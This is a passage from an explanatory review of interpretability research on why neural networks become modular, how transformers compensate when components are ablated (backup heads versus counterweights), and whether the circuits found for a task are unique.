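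Other runs helped isolate the cause of the modularity. Selecting for a random score instead of the connection cost did not have the same effect, so adding just any second objective is not enough. Modular networks also did not appear when mutations were ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one. They did appear when the number of connections was penalized. They also appeared under the original connection cost when the inputs were placed in random positions, so the distance between left and right pixels does not explain the result.

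Clune and colleagues also searched for the most accurate network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfect networks with and without modules, but the perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were modular. The task therefore allows modularity without requiring it, and selection for low connection cost favors it.

Not all of this modularity reflects the task. Penalizing connections also raised Q when the networks had to report whether any four of the eight pixels were on, which requires combining information from both sides. The resulting Q was lower than on the original task. Even among randomly generated networks, those that would incur a smaller penalty tended to be more modular. A high Q can thus be a by-product of having few connections.

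A connection cost can produce modules without evolution. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* applied one in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards. As the cost rose, networks that steered an agent through simple environments developed separate modules for its two directions of movement. At still higher costs, they used only information about the goal, and beyond a certain point their rewards collapsed.

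Ordinary training usually doesn't penalise the number of connections. Weight decay penalises squared weights, which can favour having more connections. Suppose two units carry the same signal, and the next layer needs that signal at strength 1. A single connection of weight 1 has a squared weight of 1, while two connections of weight 0.5 have squared weights that add up to only 0.5. Weight decay therefore favours two connections, where a penalty on their number would favour one.

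### Dropout, pruning and penalties

Filan and colleagues trained image classifiers by gradient descent and tested pressures closer to normal practice. One was dropout, which sets random units to zero during training. It made the networks more modular, although the researchers had expected that it might do the opposite, since a unit that can lose any of its inputs should draw on many. In pruned perceptrons divided into four clusters, the share of a cluster's weight that went to other clusters fell from 50% to 46% on MNIST, from 47% to 43% on Fashion-MNIST and from 52% to 46% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, nine of the ten networks trained with dropout were more modular than all their shuffled copies, compared with one of the ten trained without it.

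Lange and colleagues found that dropout makes units behave almost identically, so some of these clusters may consist of near-copies rather than units with distinct functions. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports modular connections from a penalty based on another kind of noise, so dropout may not be the only form of noise that promotes modularity.

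The effect of learning is harder to isolate, because every trained network has also gone through thousands of updates. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes an attempt to separate learning from updating by training networks on random images with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing, and after pruning none of them was more modular than all its shuffled copies. With 3,000 images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised every label, and each was more modular than all its shuffled copies. On average, 47% of the weight of a cluster's connections went to other clusters, compared with 50% in the shuffled copies, which is almost the same as on Fashion-MNIST.

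Weight updates alone were not enough to produce the clusters. Learning alone was not enough either, because the networks that memorised the random labels were no more modular before pruning than networks with random weights. The clusters also cannot reflect a division in the task, because random labels have no natural parts for modules to match.

Training on a divisible task seems to make networks slightly more modular. Filan and colleagues placed two digits side by side and trained some networks to give the last digit of their sum, so that 7 and 5 give 2. They trained other networks to name the digit when both were the same. The first task encourages a network to process each half separately. Networks trained on it were more modular than the others when each was measured relative to its shuffled copies, but not in absolute terms.

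Filan and colleagues also trained networks directly for modularity, by penalizing weights that do not divide well into clusters. They used small networks, shrunken images of digits and 12 clusters. After pruning, the penalty reduced the share of weight leaving a cluster from 59% to 46%, but accuracy on new images fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Without pruning, the penalty reduced the share from 84% to 74% without reducing accuracy. However, shuffling the weights of these networks lowered the share further, to 68%, so the penalty may have changed the sizes of the weights more than their arrangement.

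Another experiment changed only the starting weights. Before training, Filan and colleagues gave each hidden unit one of ten labels at random. They multiplied weights between units with the same label by 4.6 and all other weights by 0.6, which left the average size unchanged. They then trained the networks normally. The perceptrons ended up more modular than usual and just as accurate. In convolutional networks, a milder version of the change had much less effect. Since the labels were unrelated to the images, at least some networks can preserve groupings that were assigned at random.

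These experiments do not explain the modularity of language models. Engineers do not usually prune a language model during training or penalise it for poorly separated clusters. They commonly use weight decay, which penalises large weights, but such penalties had irregular effects in the image classifiers. Sparsity can also make weights more modular without separating functions, as it did in Zhang's pruned transformer.

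### Three accounts for language models

One explanation for modularity in language models is that it avoids interference between tasks. Suppose one task works best when a weight is 1 and another when it is −1, and each task's loss is the squared distance from its best value. If the tasks share a single weight, the lowest possible total loss is 2, reached when the weight is 0. If each task has its own weight, the total loss can be 0. Training should therefore separate tasks that need different values. Tasks that need the same value can share a weight without increasing the loss.

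Another explanation is that the division comes from the data. Tasks with different vocabularies could use separate neurons even if the tasks never interfered with each other.

A third explanation is that the division arises by chance early in training. Small random differences make some neurons slightly better at a task, and further training reinforces the difference. If so, runs with different starting weights should group the tasks differently. Han and colleagues found similar divisions in all six models, which is evidence that chance does not determine which tasks are grouped together, though chance could still determine which neurons each task uses.

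The three accounts can be true of different parts of the process. For example, the data might create a rough division that interference then sharpens. To tell the accounts apart, researchers need to observe a network before and during training, but most studies of modularity examine only trained models.

### Overlap before any learning

Li and Li (*Pre-carved Niches*, 2026) trained Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, from random weights in two runs. At every step, they applied the attribution patching that Han and colleagues had used on finished models. They tested 14 tasks: eight on language, four on physical properties such as buoyancy, and two on other people's mental states. For each task, they selected the highest-scoring 1% of neurons, which came to 983.

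Before any training, two of the language tasks already shared 15.3% of their selected neurons, or about 150. That is about 3.6 times the 4.2% baseline Li and Li used for comparison. They conclude that the map of tasks is "pre-carved" by the structure of the tasks and the untrained network.

That conclusion goes well beyond what the figure shows. The two tasks are nearly the same, since both test whether a noun agrees with a word such as "this" or "these", one with regular nouns such as "cats" and the other with irregular ones such as "children". The baseline is their average overlap with a third version, in which an adjective comes before the noun. The 3.6 therefore comes from comparing closely related grammar tasks, not tasks from different domains.

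The result also depends heavily on the baseline. Two random sets of 1% would share 1% of their neurons, so the overlap is about 15 times what chance would give. Li and Li reject this comparison because it exaggerates the effect. But their baseline comes from the first step of training. Before training, the pairs that include the adjective task shared only about 2.8%, and the overlap is more than five times that.

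Word position may explain much of the pattern. In attribution patching, a neuron scores zero if its activity is the same on both prompts. In the two similar tasks, the last word before the answer, such as "this" or "these", differs between the prompts. In the third task, the last word is an adjective that is the same in both. The first perceptron layer in Pythia models receives only the current word, because attention has not yet brought in earlier ones, so its neurons would respond to the change in the two similar tasks but not in the third. Li and Li's results fit this explanation. The two similar tasks had 39% to 45% of their selected neurons in the first of the 24 layers, while every neuron in that layer scored exactly zero on the third task.

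If this explanation is right, inserting any unchanging word before the noun should also bring the first layer's scores to zero. But Li and Li report that a random word or punctuation mark in that position made little difference, and they list the contradiction as an open problem.

Attribution patching can find overlap in a network that has learned nothing, so researchers who use it to study modularity should run the same prompts through an untrained copy of the model and report how much the overlap changes with training. They should also vary the wording of the prompts, because in Li and Li's tests with artificial text, changing the answer word replaced about 85% of the neurons selected for a task.

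### What changed during training

The overlap between the two similar tasks grew a good deal during training. In one run, it stayed near its starting level for 17 steps, rose sharply around step 19, and jumped again at step 80. By step 85 it was 54%, most of which was not there at the start. The other run had two similar jumps at slightly different steps. The individual neurons kept changing even while the total overlap stayed high.

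The physical tasks, by contrast, shared on average about as many neurons with other domains as with one another, and the ratio stayed close to 1 apart from a brief rise around step 20. The model had also barely begun to learn them. Li and Li propose that modularity appears only in domains the model is learning. Their data support this reading better than the idea that Han and colleagues' domains exist before training, since the untrained network had no separate physical domain.

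Li and Li argue that avoiding interference cannot have caused the division, because the overlap comes before learning. But it could still explain the later changes. Their evidence on this is inconsistent: in one run, the tasks' demands on the shared neurons conflicted as the set grew and then agreed again, while in the other the conflict was much weaker. The amount of early overlap hardly varied between sets of starting weights, which counts against pure accident, although chance may have influenced which neurons were chosen and when the jumps happened.

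*Pre-carved Niches* is a small preprint whose results nobody has independently replicated. The two runs used different numerical precision and may have differed in other ways. They covered at most about 165 steps, or 350 million word pieces, a tiny part of the text a language model normally learns from. Even if the results hold, they describe only the beginning of training and do not show how the domains in a finished model formed.

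### An experiment to separate the accounts

Researchers could make the accounts predict different groupings by training small transformers on four tasks:

- addition written in digits
- multiplication written in digits
- addition written in letters that stand for digits
- multiplication written in letters that stand for digits

If modules follow the symbols in the data, the two tasks that use digits should share neurons, and so should the two that use letters. If modules follow the calculations, the two addition tasks should share neurons despite their different symbols. If the division into modules is an accident, the grouping should vary from run to run, so the experiment needs many sets of starting weights. In each case, the researchers would subtract the overlap already present in the untrained network and use ablation to check that the shared neurons matter for both tasks.

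Tasks might share neurons simply because one solution serves both, so grouping by calculation would not prove that interference caused it. To test this, the researchers could repeat the training with the same data and starting weights, but remove the conflict between tasks by subtracting from one task's update, at each step, whatever would increase the loss on another. Interference could not be the reason if addition and multiplication still separated as much as before, but it would be at least part of the reason if they separated much less.

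## Whether redundancy and robustness explain self-repair

Redundancy, like modularity, is a general principle people use to explain trained networks. It seems well suited to explaining self-repair, where removing part of a language model does less harm than that part's contribution would suggest. Researchers have studied self-repair both as a case of robustness and component by component, so we can compare the two kinds of explanation.

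### Direct and total effects

The components of a transformer add their outputs to the residual stream, and the model converts the final sum into a score for each possible next word. A component's direct effect on a word is the amount its own output adds to that word's score. Its total effect also includes its influence on the score through later components. Researchers measure the total effect by ablating the component, recomputing the outputs of later components, and recording how the score changes.

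Ablating a component often lowers the score by less than the component's direct effect, even though later components also lose any information it supplied. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the difference between the direct effect and the drop in score. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

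Kevin Wang and others first described the effect in 2022, in GPT-2 small. They studied sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, the name movers, help write this name to the residual stream. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that the right name's score exceeded the wrong one's by 2.57 in the intact model and still by 2.29 after they ablated all three heads. The combined direct effect of eight other heads, known as backup name movers, had risen from 0.57 to 1.68.

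McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they did this to an attention layer, the direct effect of a later attention layer often increased. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late perceptron layers, which normally lower the score of the model's preferred word, also lowered it less after the replacement.

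Together, the two changes restored about 70% of the lost score when a middle layer was ablated. Attention accounted for more of the response to ablations of earlier layers. When layer 23 of 32 was ablated, almost all of the response came from the perceptron layers.

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of a single task. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the right word's score rose when the head was removed. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanism.

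### Repair by rescaling and by reduced opposition

One mechanism they found requires no change in any later head or neuron. Before the model computes the scores, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions count for more. Suppose a word's score is 10, a head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head makes everything else count for 2% more. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

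Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough indication. The method of ablation also affects how often the divisor shrinks. For one head in Pythia-160M, they found that the divisor shrank on all of the words where the head had its largest direct effects when they set its output to zero, and on 91% of them when they replaced it with its output from other text.

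Rescaling multiplies every word's score by the same factor, so it cannot change which word ranks first. It can still mislead researchers who look at only one word's score. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) reports that when researchers remove components from GPT-2 and measure the effect on the raw score, the result can even have the wrong sign. Oskin therefore recommends measuring the correct word's score minus the highest score among the other words.

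The other mechanism explains the change in the perceptron layers. Some neurons lower a word's score in response to an earlier component that raises it. In Rushing and Nanda's example, an early component adds x to the score and a later one subtracts 0.7x. If ablating the first component also stops the subtraction, the score falls by only 0.3x, which counts as 0.7x of self-repair.

A few neurons can account for much of the self-repair. In over 40% of the cases examined in Llama-7B, a single neuron, out of 11,008 in the last layer, made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect. But the neurons differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, any given neuron was among the ten largest contributors to self-repair in at most 16% of cases. A list of the neurons that compensate on one prompt may therefore be of little use for another.

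### Protection against damage that never happens

If redundancy explains self-repair, ablating a head has little effect on performance because other components can do the same computation. But heads do not fail in normal use, and ordinary training does not reward a network for withstanding such failures. McGrath and colleagues point out that parameters used to protect against them appear to be wasted.

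Dropout would supply the missing reward for redundancy, and Wang and others suggested that it caused the backup heads in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues say their results disprove this, because their Chinchilla model was trained without any form of dropout. The results show only that self-repair can arise without dropout, so dropout could still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

McGrath and colleagues offer another possibility, which they describe as conjecture. A training update may occasionally break a component. A network that could tolerate this would have an advantage during training, even though the protection would be useless afterwards. To test the idea, researchers would first have to show that ordinary updates break components often enough to matter.

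Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair results from the way a model builds up its answer. On their iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds an estimate of the answer, and each layer reduces the remaining error. Several heads may be able to copy a name, and the earliest one usually does so and leaves a signal that the name has been copied. If researchers ablate that head, the signal is missing and a later head copies the name. On this account the heads are redundant, but the model's tolerance of damage is a by-product rather than a form of protection.

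There is some evidence for this. The backup name movers copy names in other kinds of text, so they have a use beyond backup. They also start copying names when given the same residual stream that the name movers received. Some heads have a smaller direct effect when researchers add the head's output to its own input, as expected if the output signals that the job is done. However, Rushing and Nanda say that heads for certain basic operations, such as looking up the previous word, do not seem to show self-repair.

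### Backups and counterweights

All these explanations of why a model would have spare components assume that it does have them. A small loss after ablation is not enough to show that. Suppose head A adds 3 points to the score of the right word, and removing it costs only 1 point because a later head, B, changes its output by 2. There are two ways this could happen:

- B is a backup. It adds nothing while A is present and adds 2 when A is gone.
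- B is a counterweight. It subtracts 2 in response to A and stops when A is gone.

The table gives the combined contribution of the two heads in each case.

| | Both present | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is a backup | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B is a counterweight | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Removing A causes a 1-point loss either way, but a model with the backup keeps two thirds of the heads' support for the right word, while a model with the counterweight loses all of it. In the second case, the loss is small because B had already cancelled most of A's contribution, and nothing replaces A. Redundancy therefore explains the small loss only if B is a backup.

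Removing B alone would show whether it is a backup or a counterweight. The score would stay the same if B is a backup, but rise from 1 to 3 if B is a counterweight. Researchers sometimes remove A while holding B at its original output, to see whether B's response matters. In the example, this test doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the combined contribution falls by 2 points in both, from 2 to 0 with a backup and from 0 to −2 with a counterweight.

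McGrath and colleagues had drawn the same distinction with a small mathematical model, calling the two cases self-repair and erasure. Their 70% figure combines both. In their results, the growing attention layers look like backups and the late perceptron layers like counterweights.

### Evidence for backups

Gong and colleagues designed a method that can separate the two cases. They measure how much ablating each head changes the output, first in the intact model and then with the name movers already removed, and rank the heads by how much this effect grows. In the example, removing A first raises the effect of removing B from 0 to 2 points if B is a backup, and lowers it from 2 to 0 if B is a counterweight.

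They used this method to rank the 141 heads of GPT-2 small other than the three name movers. The ranking scored 0.941 at separating the eight known backups from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads at a similar depth, which did similar damage, lowered the score to about 0.40, so the backups were responding to the loss of the name movers in particular. Fixing the LayerNorm divisor at its original value raised the score to 0.983, so rescaling did not cause the result.

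This is good evidence that most of these heads become more important when the name movers are missing. Their combined direct effect of 0.57 in the intact model also has the sign expected of backups, although it shows that they already contribute when the name movers are present. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups at their original outputs, the right name's lead fell by a further 0.57. By the reasoning above, that drop alone would not have ruled out counterweights.

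The evidence was weaker in 12 further tests on four groups of heads, in which Gong and colleagues compared their ranking with a direct measure of repair. The ranking and the measure agreed better than chance in 11 of the tests, but their average correlation was only 0.123.

### Ablation in measured doses

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair comes from counterweights that are active all the time. Most studies only compare a model with and without a component. That comparison cannot show whether a later component switches on or responds gradually, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the earlier component's signal in steps.

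They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The paper calls them the core. If a core neuron's activity is a on one statement, and m is halfway between a and its activity on the partner, a dose λ sets it to

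m + λ(a − m)

A dose of 1 leaves the activity unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the partner's activity.

Suppose the activity is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so their average, m, is 3. Replacing the activity with m gives a dose of 0. Setting the activity to zero gives a dose of −1.5 on the true statement and 1.5 on the false one. Zero ablation would push the model towards "false" on both statements, more strongly than an ordinary false statement does, instead of removing the signal.

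This may explain some of the noise in earlier results. When researchers replace a neuron's activity with its activity on a randomly chosen statement, the dose is near 1 if the two statements are both true or both false, and near −1 if one is true and the other false. The same ablation therefore does almost nothing in some runs and reverses the signal in others. Ahmad and colleagues did not reanalyse the earlier experiments to see how much of the noise this explains.

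At each dose, they measured the contribution of 81 later units, mostly single neurons. They swapped a unit's activity for its value on the partner statement, in a model whose core had received the corresponding dose, and recorded how far the right verdict's lead fell. A positive contribution supports the verdict and a negative one opposes it. Between doses of −1 and 1, they fitted a straight line to each unit:

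contribution = b + γλ

where b is the contribution when the core's signal is absent and γ is the slope. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units. It was negative for 52 of these, which the paper calls counterweights, and positive for 16, which it calls relays. The proportion may not hold for other units, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights affect words connected with truth or falsity.

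They fitted the lines at doses of −1, 0 and 1, then tested them at −0.5 and 0.5. The lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model. A curve fitted the same results better, and the response levelled off beyond a dose of −1, so the straight line is an approximation over a limited range.

The slopes also have some basis in the weights. Within each model, the size of a unit's slope correlated at 0.55 to 0.82 with how closely its input weights match the direction in which the core writes, which researchers can calculate without running the model. This match does not predict whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay, and it correlates about equally well with the unit's effect in the intact model.

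### A negative slope is not always opposition

The paper's definition of a counterweight is broader than the one in the example. Let the dose λ be 1 when head A is intact and 0 when its signal is gone. If B's output changes linearly between the two, the backup contributes 2 − 2λ and the counterweight contributes −2λ. Both slopes are −2, so both heads would be counterweights under the paper's definition. They differ in the intercept b, which is 2 for the backup and 0 for the counterweight.

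Ahmad and colleagues give b for one featured unit in each model. The next table uses their fitted lines, averaged over true and false statements.

| Model | Contribution with the core intact | Contribution with its signal removed | Dose at which the line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.94 | −0.22 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −2.95 | −1.79 | −1.5 |
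| Mistral-7B | −0.79 | −0.39 | −1.0 |

All four units oppose the right verdict in the intact model, and they still oppose it, less strongly, when the core's signal is gone. They begin to support it only after the signal has reversed. This makes them counterweights in the narrow sense, not backups. But they are among the clearest cases in each model, and Ahmad and colleagues describe some of the other units as inert in the intact model. An inert unit with a negative slope starts to help as the core's signal weakens, which is what a backup does.

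A straight-line average response also does not prove that a unit responds gradually on each prompt. Each point is an average over 478 to 598 pairs of statements, so the line would still be straight if the unit switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair, with those doses spread evenly. Plotting the response for individual pairs would show whether this happens.

The name-mover circuit is the best place to compare the two accounts. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in two of the name movers and measured how ten later heads responded. Seven responded roughly linearly, with a reliable slope, and all seven slopes were negative. Head L10.h7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Earlier research had found that L10.h7 suppresses the word the model is about to predict, so it is a counterweight in the narrow sense.

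Five of the other six are backup name movers, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup behaviour is the release of opposition that was already present. This explanation fits L10.h7 well but fits the backup name movers less well, because Gong and colleagues found that these heads' combined direct effect supports the right name before any ablation. The two papers measure different quantities, and a head that raises the name's score directly could lower it through later heads. Still, the simplest reading is that L10.h7 strongly lowers the right name's score and that several weaker backups are already partly active before ablation.

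It is therefore premature to claim that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task at one position in the text, and this one circuit. They acknowledge that their results do not rule out components that are inactive until an ablation. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, but swapping a neuron's activity for another natural value does not necessarily shrink the residual stream as setting it to zero does, so their result does not conflict with the larger effect that Rushing and Nanda reported.

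Oskin provides independent evidence that opposition is common. In 18 models, the contributions that lowered the predicted word's score added up to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. For a net contribution of 1 point, that is about 8 points for the word and 7 against it. Oskin also trained a model with GPT-2 small's design. Removing its most helpful components lowered the score by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions.

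Much of this opposition may be unrelated to compensation. Oskin looked for components that suppress only a losing word and found none, because the components that lowered its score lowered other words' scores just as much. Oskin attributes most of the opposing contributions to carrying information between layers and keeping it organised. To measure how much of the opposition is compensation, researchers would have to vary the signal in the components that support the word, as Ahmad and colleagues did with the core.

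### Damping as a design principle

If the counterweight finding holds up, it is a general principle. Suppose one component adds an amount a to a score, and later components subtract a fixed share g of whatever it adds. Together they contribute (1 − g)a, so removing the first component lowers the score by (1 − g)a instead of a. With a = 3 and g = 2/3, the score falls by 1. This holds whether the later components are heads or neurons. It also implies that the score would fall by the full 3 points if the later components could not respond to the removal.

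The arrangement is an incoherent feedforward loop, a pattern that can also produce adaptation in cells. A proponent of design principles can therefore accept the result and give up only the claim that redundancy explains self-repair. A mechanist in Fang's sense can also accept the result and call the loop an abstract mechanism.

The case supports the mechanists' view of how to choose between principles. A backup that replaces a share g of the lost contribution also leaves a loss of (1 − g)a. Because damping and redundancy predict the same loss, data on how well models survive the removal of A can't show which one applies. Researchers had to measure what B does before and after the removal. They would also have to measure g for each component, and Rushing and Nanda's results suggest that g varies from prompt to prompt.

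The pattern of connections also does not show whether a later head is a backup or a counterweight. All components add to the residual stream, so a later head can respond to what an earlier one wrote. This makes compensation possible in either case.

Neither principle explains why training would produce a neuron that works against the right answer. One possible reason is that the loss penalises overconfidence. If a word is right 80% of the time and there is one alternative, giving the word a probability of 99% results in an average loss of 0.93, compared with 0.50 for 80%. Damping a strong signal could therefore lower the loss. But training could get the same result by making the first component write less, so this explanation is incomplete. Ahmad and colleagues found the same responses in versions of the models without instruction training, which suggests that the responses arise while a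 model learns to predict text.

An experiment could test whether protection against damage helps explain self-repair. Researchers would train pairs of models from the same starting weights, one with dropout and one without, and classify the later components by what they contribute before and after an ablation. If backups exist because they protect the network, dropout should produce more of them. It should not have the same effect on counterweights, because counterweights don't help the damaged model give the right answer.

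## Whether circuits can be traced and are unique

Researchers could tell backups from counterweights by measuring individual components. The mechanist view also depends on two assumptions that are open to doubt: that people can trace how a network's components affect one another, and that one particular circuit explains each behaviour.

### A robot without separable subtasks

The philosophers Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen (2013), in *Evolution and Modularity*, argue that selection can produce systems that nobody can take apart in this way. On their account, people understand a system if they can work out what would happen if something in it were different. Mechanists usually reach this understanding by splitting a task into simpler subtasks and finding the part that performs each one. This works only if changing one subtask has limited effects on the rest.

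Their example is Robby, a simulated robot from a textbook exercise by Melanie Mitchell. Robby collects cans on a 10-by-10 grid. It has no memory and sees only its own square and the four next to it. Each square is empty, holds a can or is a wall, so there are 3⁵ = 243 possible views. A strategy is a list of 243 actions, one for each view, such as "move north" or "pick up".

Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen started with random strategies and improved them with a genetic algorithm. In each generation, the program scored every strategy in simulated runs and paired the best ones. Each new strategy took part of its list from one parent and the rest from the other, and each entry had a 0.5% chance of changing at random. After 800 generations, the best strategies began to outscore one written by a human programmer. The final scores were 480 for the best evolved strategy and 440 for the programmer's.

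Some of the best Robbies used cans as markers. Robby left the can it was standing on, explored the neighbouring squares for more cans, and then came back for it. Leaving the can looked foolish, but it made up for Robby's lack of memory. When the grid was mostly empty, Robby also followed the walls, turned inwards when it saw a can, and then returned to the south wall.

Both habits draw on entries scattered throughout the list, so changing what Robby does in one view can make its actions in other views more or less useful. The habits also depend on the surroundings, and adding a few walls at random made a successful Robby's score collapse.

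The exercise shows that selection can produce a system without separable subtasks, but not that such systems are common. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen stress that their argument is conditional, and they mention evidence that biological control networks are usually modular. Robby is also a list of rules, not a neural network, and gradient descent does not recombine parents.

They describe such designs as beyond the understanding of unaided people but accept that a person with a computer might understand them. Robby has seven possible actions, so each of the 243 entries can be changed in six ways, giving 243 × 6 = 1,458 single changes. A computer could simulate all of these, as well as the roughly one million ways to change two entries. The results would answer many questions about what would happen if Robby were different, but they wouldn't explain why.

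The idea that cans serve as memory explains why leaving one behind is useful, and people can discover it by watching Robby, without tracing any entries. They can also test it by giving Robby a memory, which should make leaving markers much less useful. So even when people can't find subtasks in a system, they can sometimes explain it at a more general level.

### Every circuit in a small network

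Even if a network can be divided into circuits, there may be more than one way to divide it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines networks small enough that every candidate circuit can be listed. One network, with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each, computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise.

They looked for circuits by running every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 still gave the right answer every time. They then tried to interpret each unit as a logic gate. Suppose a unit's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. Counting 0.5 as "on" makes the unit an OR gate, and counting it as "off" makes it an AND gate. They kept a label only if it also fit the labels in the next layer. This left an average of 535.8 interpretations per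 circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for units that might carry it out. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". To test a match, they replaced the units' activity with the same units' activity on another input, and checked whether the output changed exactly as the algorithm predicted. They tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

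The results leave four things undetermined:

- which circuit produces the behaviour
- what the units in a given circuit compute
- which algorithm the network follows
- which units carry out a given algorithm

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and units rose from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had only one interpreted circuit.

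Méloux and colleagues found that training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations of that network, at least up to four gates. This resembles Cao and Yamins's principle that harder tasks have fewer solutions, although the study counted explanations of one network rather than different networks.

Their largest example was a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 working circuits. If the earlier layers contain any working circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

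These totals overstate the problem, because two explanations count as different even if they differ by a single connection or gate. Disagreement about which algorithm the network follows is more serious. But a subnetwork passes the test for a circuit if it works alone, even if the complete network does not rely on it.

### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar problem in GPT-2, using a task in which the model should continue "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their program switches off as many connections as it can, setting them to zero, while the remaining ones still pick the right name. It also tries to keep connections that the rest of the model fails without. For a second search, Chen and colleagues added a penalty for reusing the same connections.

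The two searches produced circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both circuits chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, 4.1% of those in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Across 20 searches with the penalty, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit.

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 contains several mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation. This would differ from self-repair, in which components respond to damage. But one of their results casts doubt on whether the circuits are independent. Removing the first circuit's connections leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%. Either the 96 shared connections are essential to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is inactive.

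With only the 11 connections from an earlier stage of the search for a common core, the model still chose the right name more than 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues then found three connections that were enough for 86.7% accuracy. These three form a path from the input to the scores through the first perceptron layer and L10.h7, the head that normally acts as a counterweight.

This path could succeed simply by exploiting a regularity in the prompts. The head has lost the connections that determine where it attends, so it should attend equally to every word so far. "John" appears twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, so if the head lowers the score of each name it attends to, it lowers John's score more than Mary's. The circuit could then pass the test even if the model gave both names very low probabilities, because the test requires only that the right name be more probable than the wrong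 one.

### Different circuits with a common core

Changing the prompts can also change the circuit researchers find. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used sequences of the form "A B C D … A B C", which the models should continue with D. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a mixture. The researchers extracted three circuits for each model and condition, 75 in total.

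The extraction program tested the connections one by one, replacing each connection's signal with the one it would have on an altered prompt. It dropped the connection if this barely changed the model's probabilities for the next word. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their connections on average, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. The difference was small but statistically reliable, so someone who compared only the connections might conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

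Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by starting with the connections shared by all five conditions and adding those specific to one band. In the largest model, the additions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the connections shared by all five and the full circuits, except in the smallest model.

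They also copied a model's internal activity from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the answer followed the copied activity at least 94% of the time. The common core was rich in attention heads with known roles in copying. Some of these heads record which word precedes each word, and later heads use that record to find the earlier sequence and copy what came next.

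A failure to find different mechanisms would mean little if the tests could not detect them, so the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy from the prompt, and the other meant it should answer from a memorised table. Six of the models learned both rules and relied on different components for each. In these models, the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other, so the tests can detect a difference in mechanism when there is one.

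The results show that the extraction program is unstable and that several small circuits can do the same job. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show that a Pythia model contains several independent routes. They compared connections between whole components, so they could have missed differences in the features inside a component.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons in a group are necessary for the group's effect. Yavuz started from a demonstration by Goodfire in which a large model answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but answered "Simba" after researchers removed 18 neurons. Removing 18 random neurons did not have this effect.

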